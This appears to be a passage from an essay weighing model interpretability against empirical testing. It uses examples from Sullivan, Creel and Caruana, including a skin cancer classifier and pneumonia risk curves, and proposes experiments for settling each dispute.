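One disagreement is about how well tests predict what happens in new places, an empirical question that researchers have to answer separately for each system. The skin cancer network that Sullivan discusses learned mostly from photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin. Tests on a wider range of patients can reveal such a limit without any knowledge of the network's procedure, which supports the defenders of testing, although someone has to think of running those tests.

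It is less clear how many serious errors people would find by reading a model that they would miss by testing it. The readable curves that Caruana and colleagues plotted revealed the problem with chronic lung disease, which the earlier pneumonia project had overlooked. This supports Creel's side, but it is only one project, and nobody knows how many errors the doctors overlooked in the curves. A better test would be to plant errors in several classifiers and compare how many of the errors people find with and without access to the rules.

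In science, the dispute is about whether researchers can connect a network to the world without first finding out which patterns it uses. Sullivan's case would be stronger if scientists had obtained an accepted explanation from a network without knowing those patterns. None of her three networks is an example of this. Before the skin cancer network existed, doctors could already explain why a suspicious mole needs a biopsy.

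The last disagreement is partly moral. Some people think a bank or a court owes reasons to the people it makes decisions about, and a lower error rate wouldn't change their minds. Evidence can still help decide whether being able to contest a decision is an adequate substitute for being given reasons. Researchers could tell some rejected applicants only that they were rejected, tell others which changes would have reversed the decision, and compare how many in each group get a wrong decision corrected.
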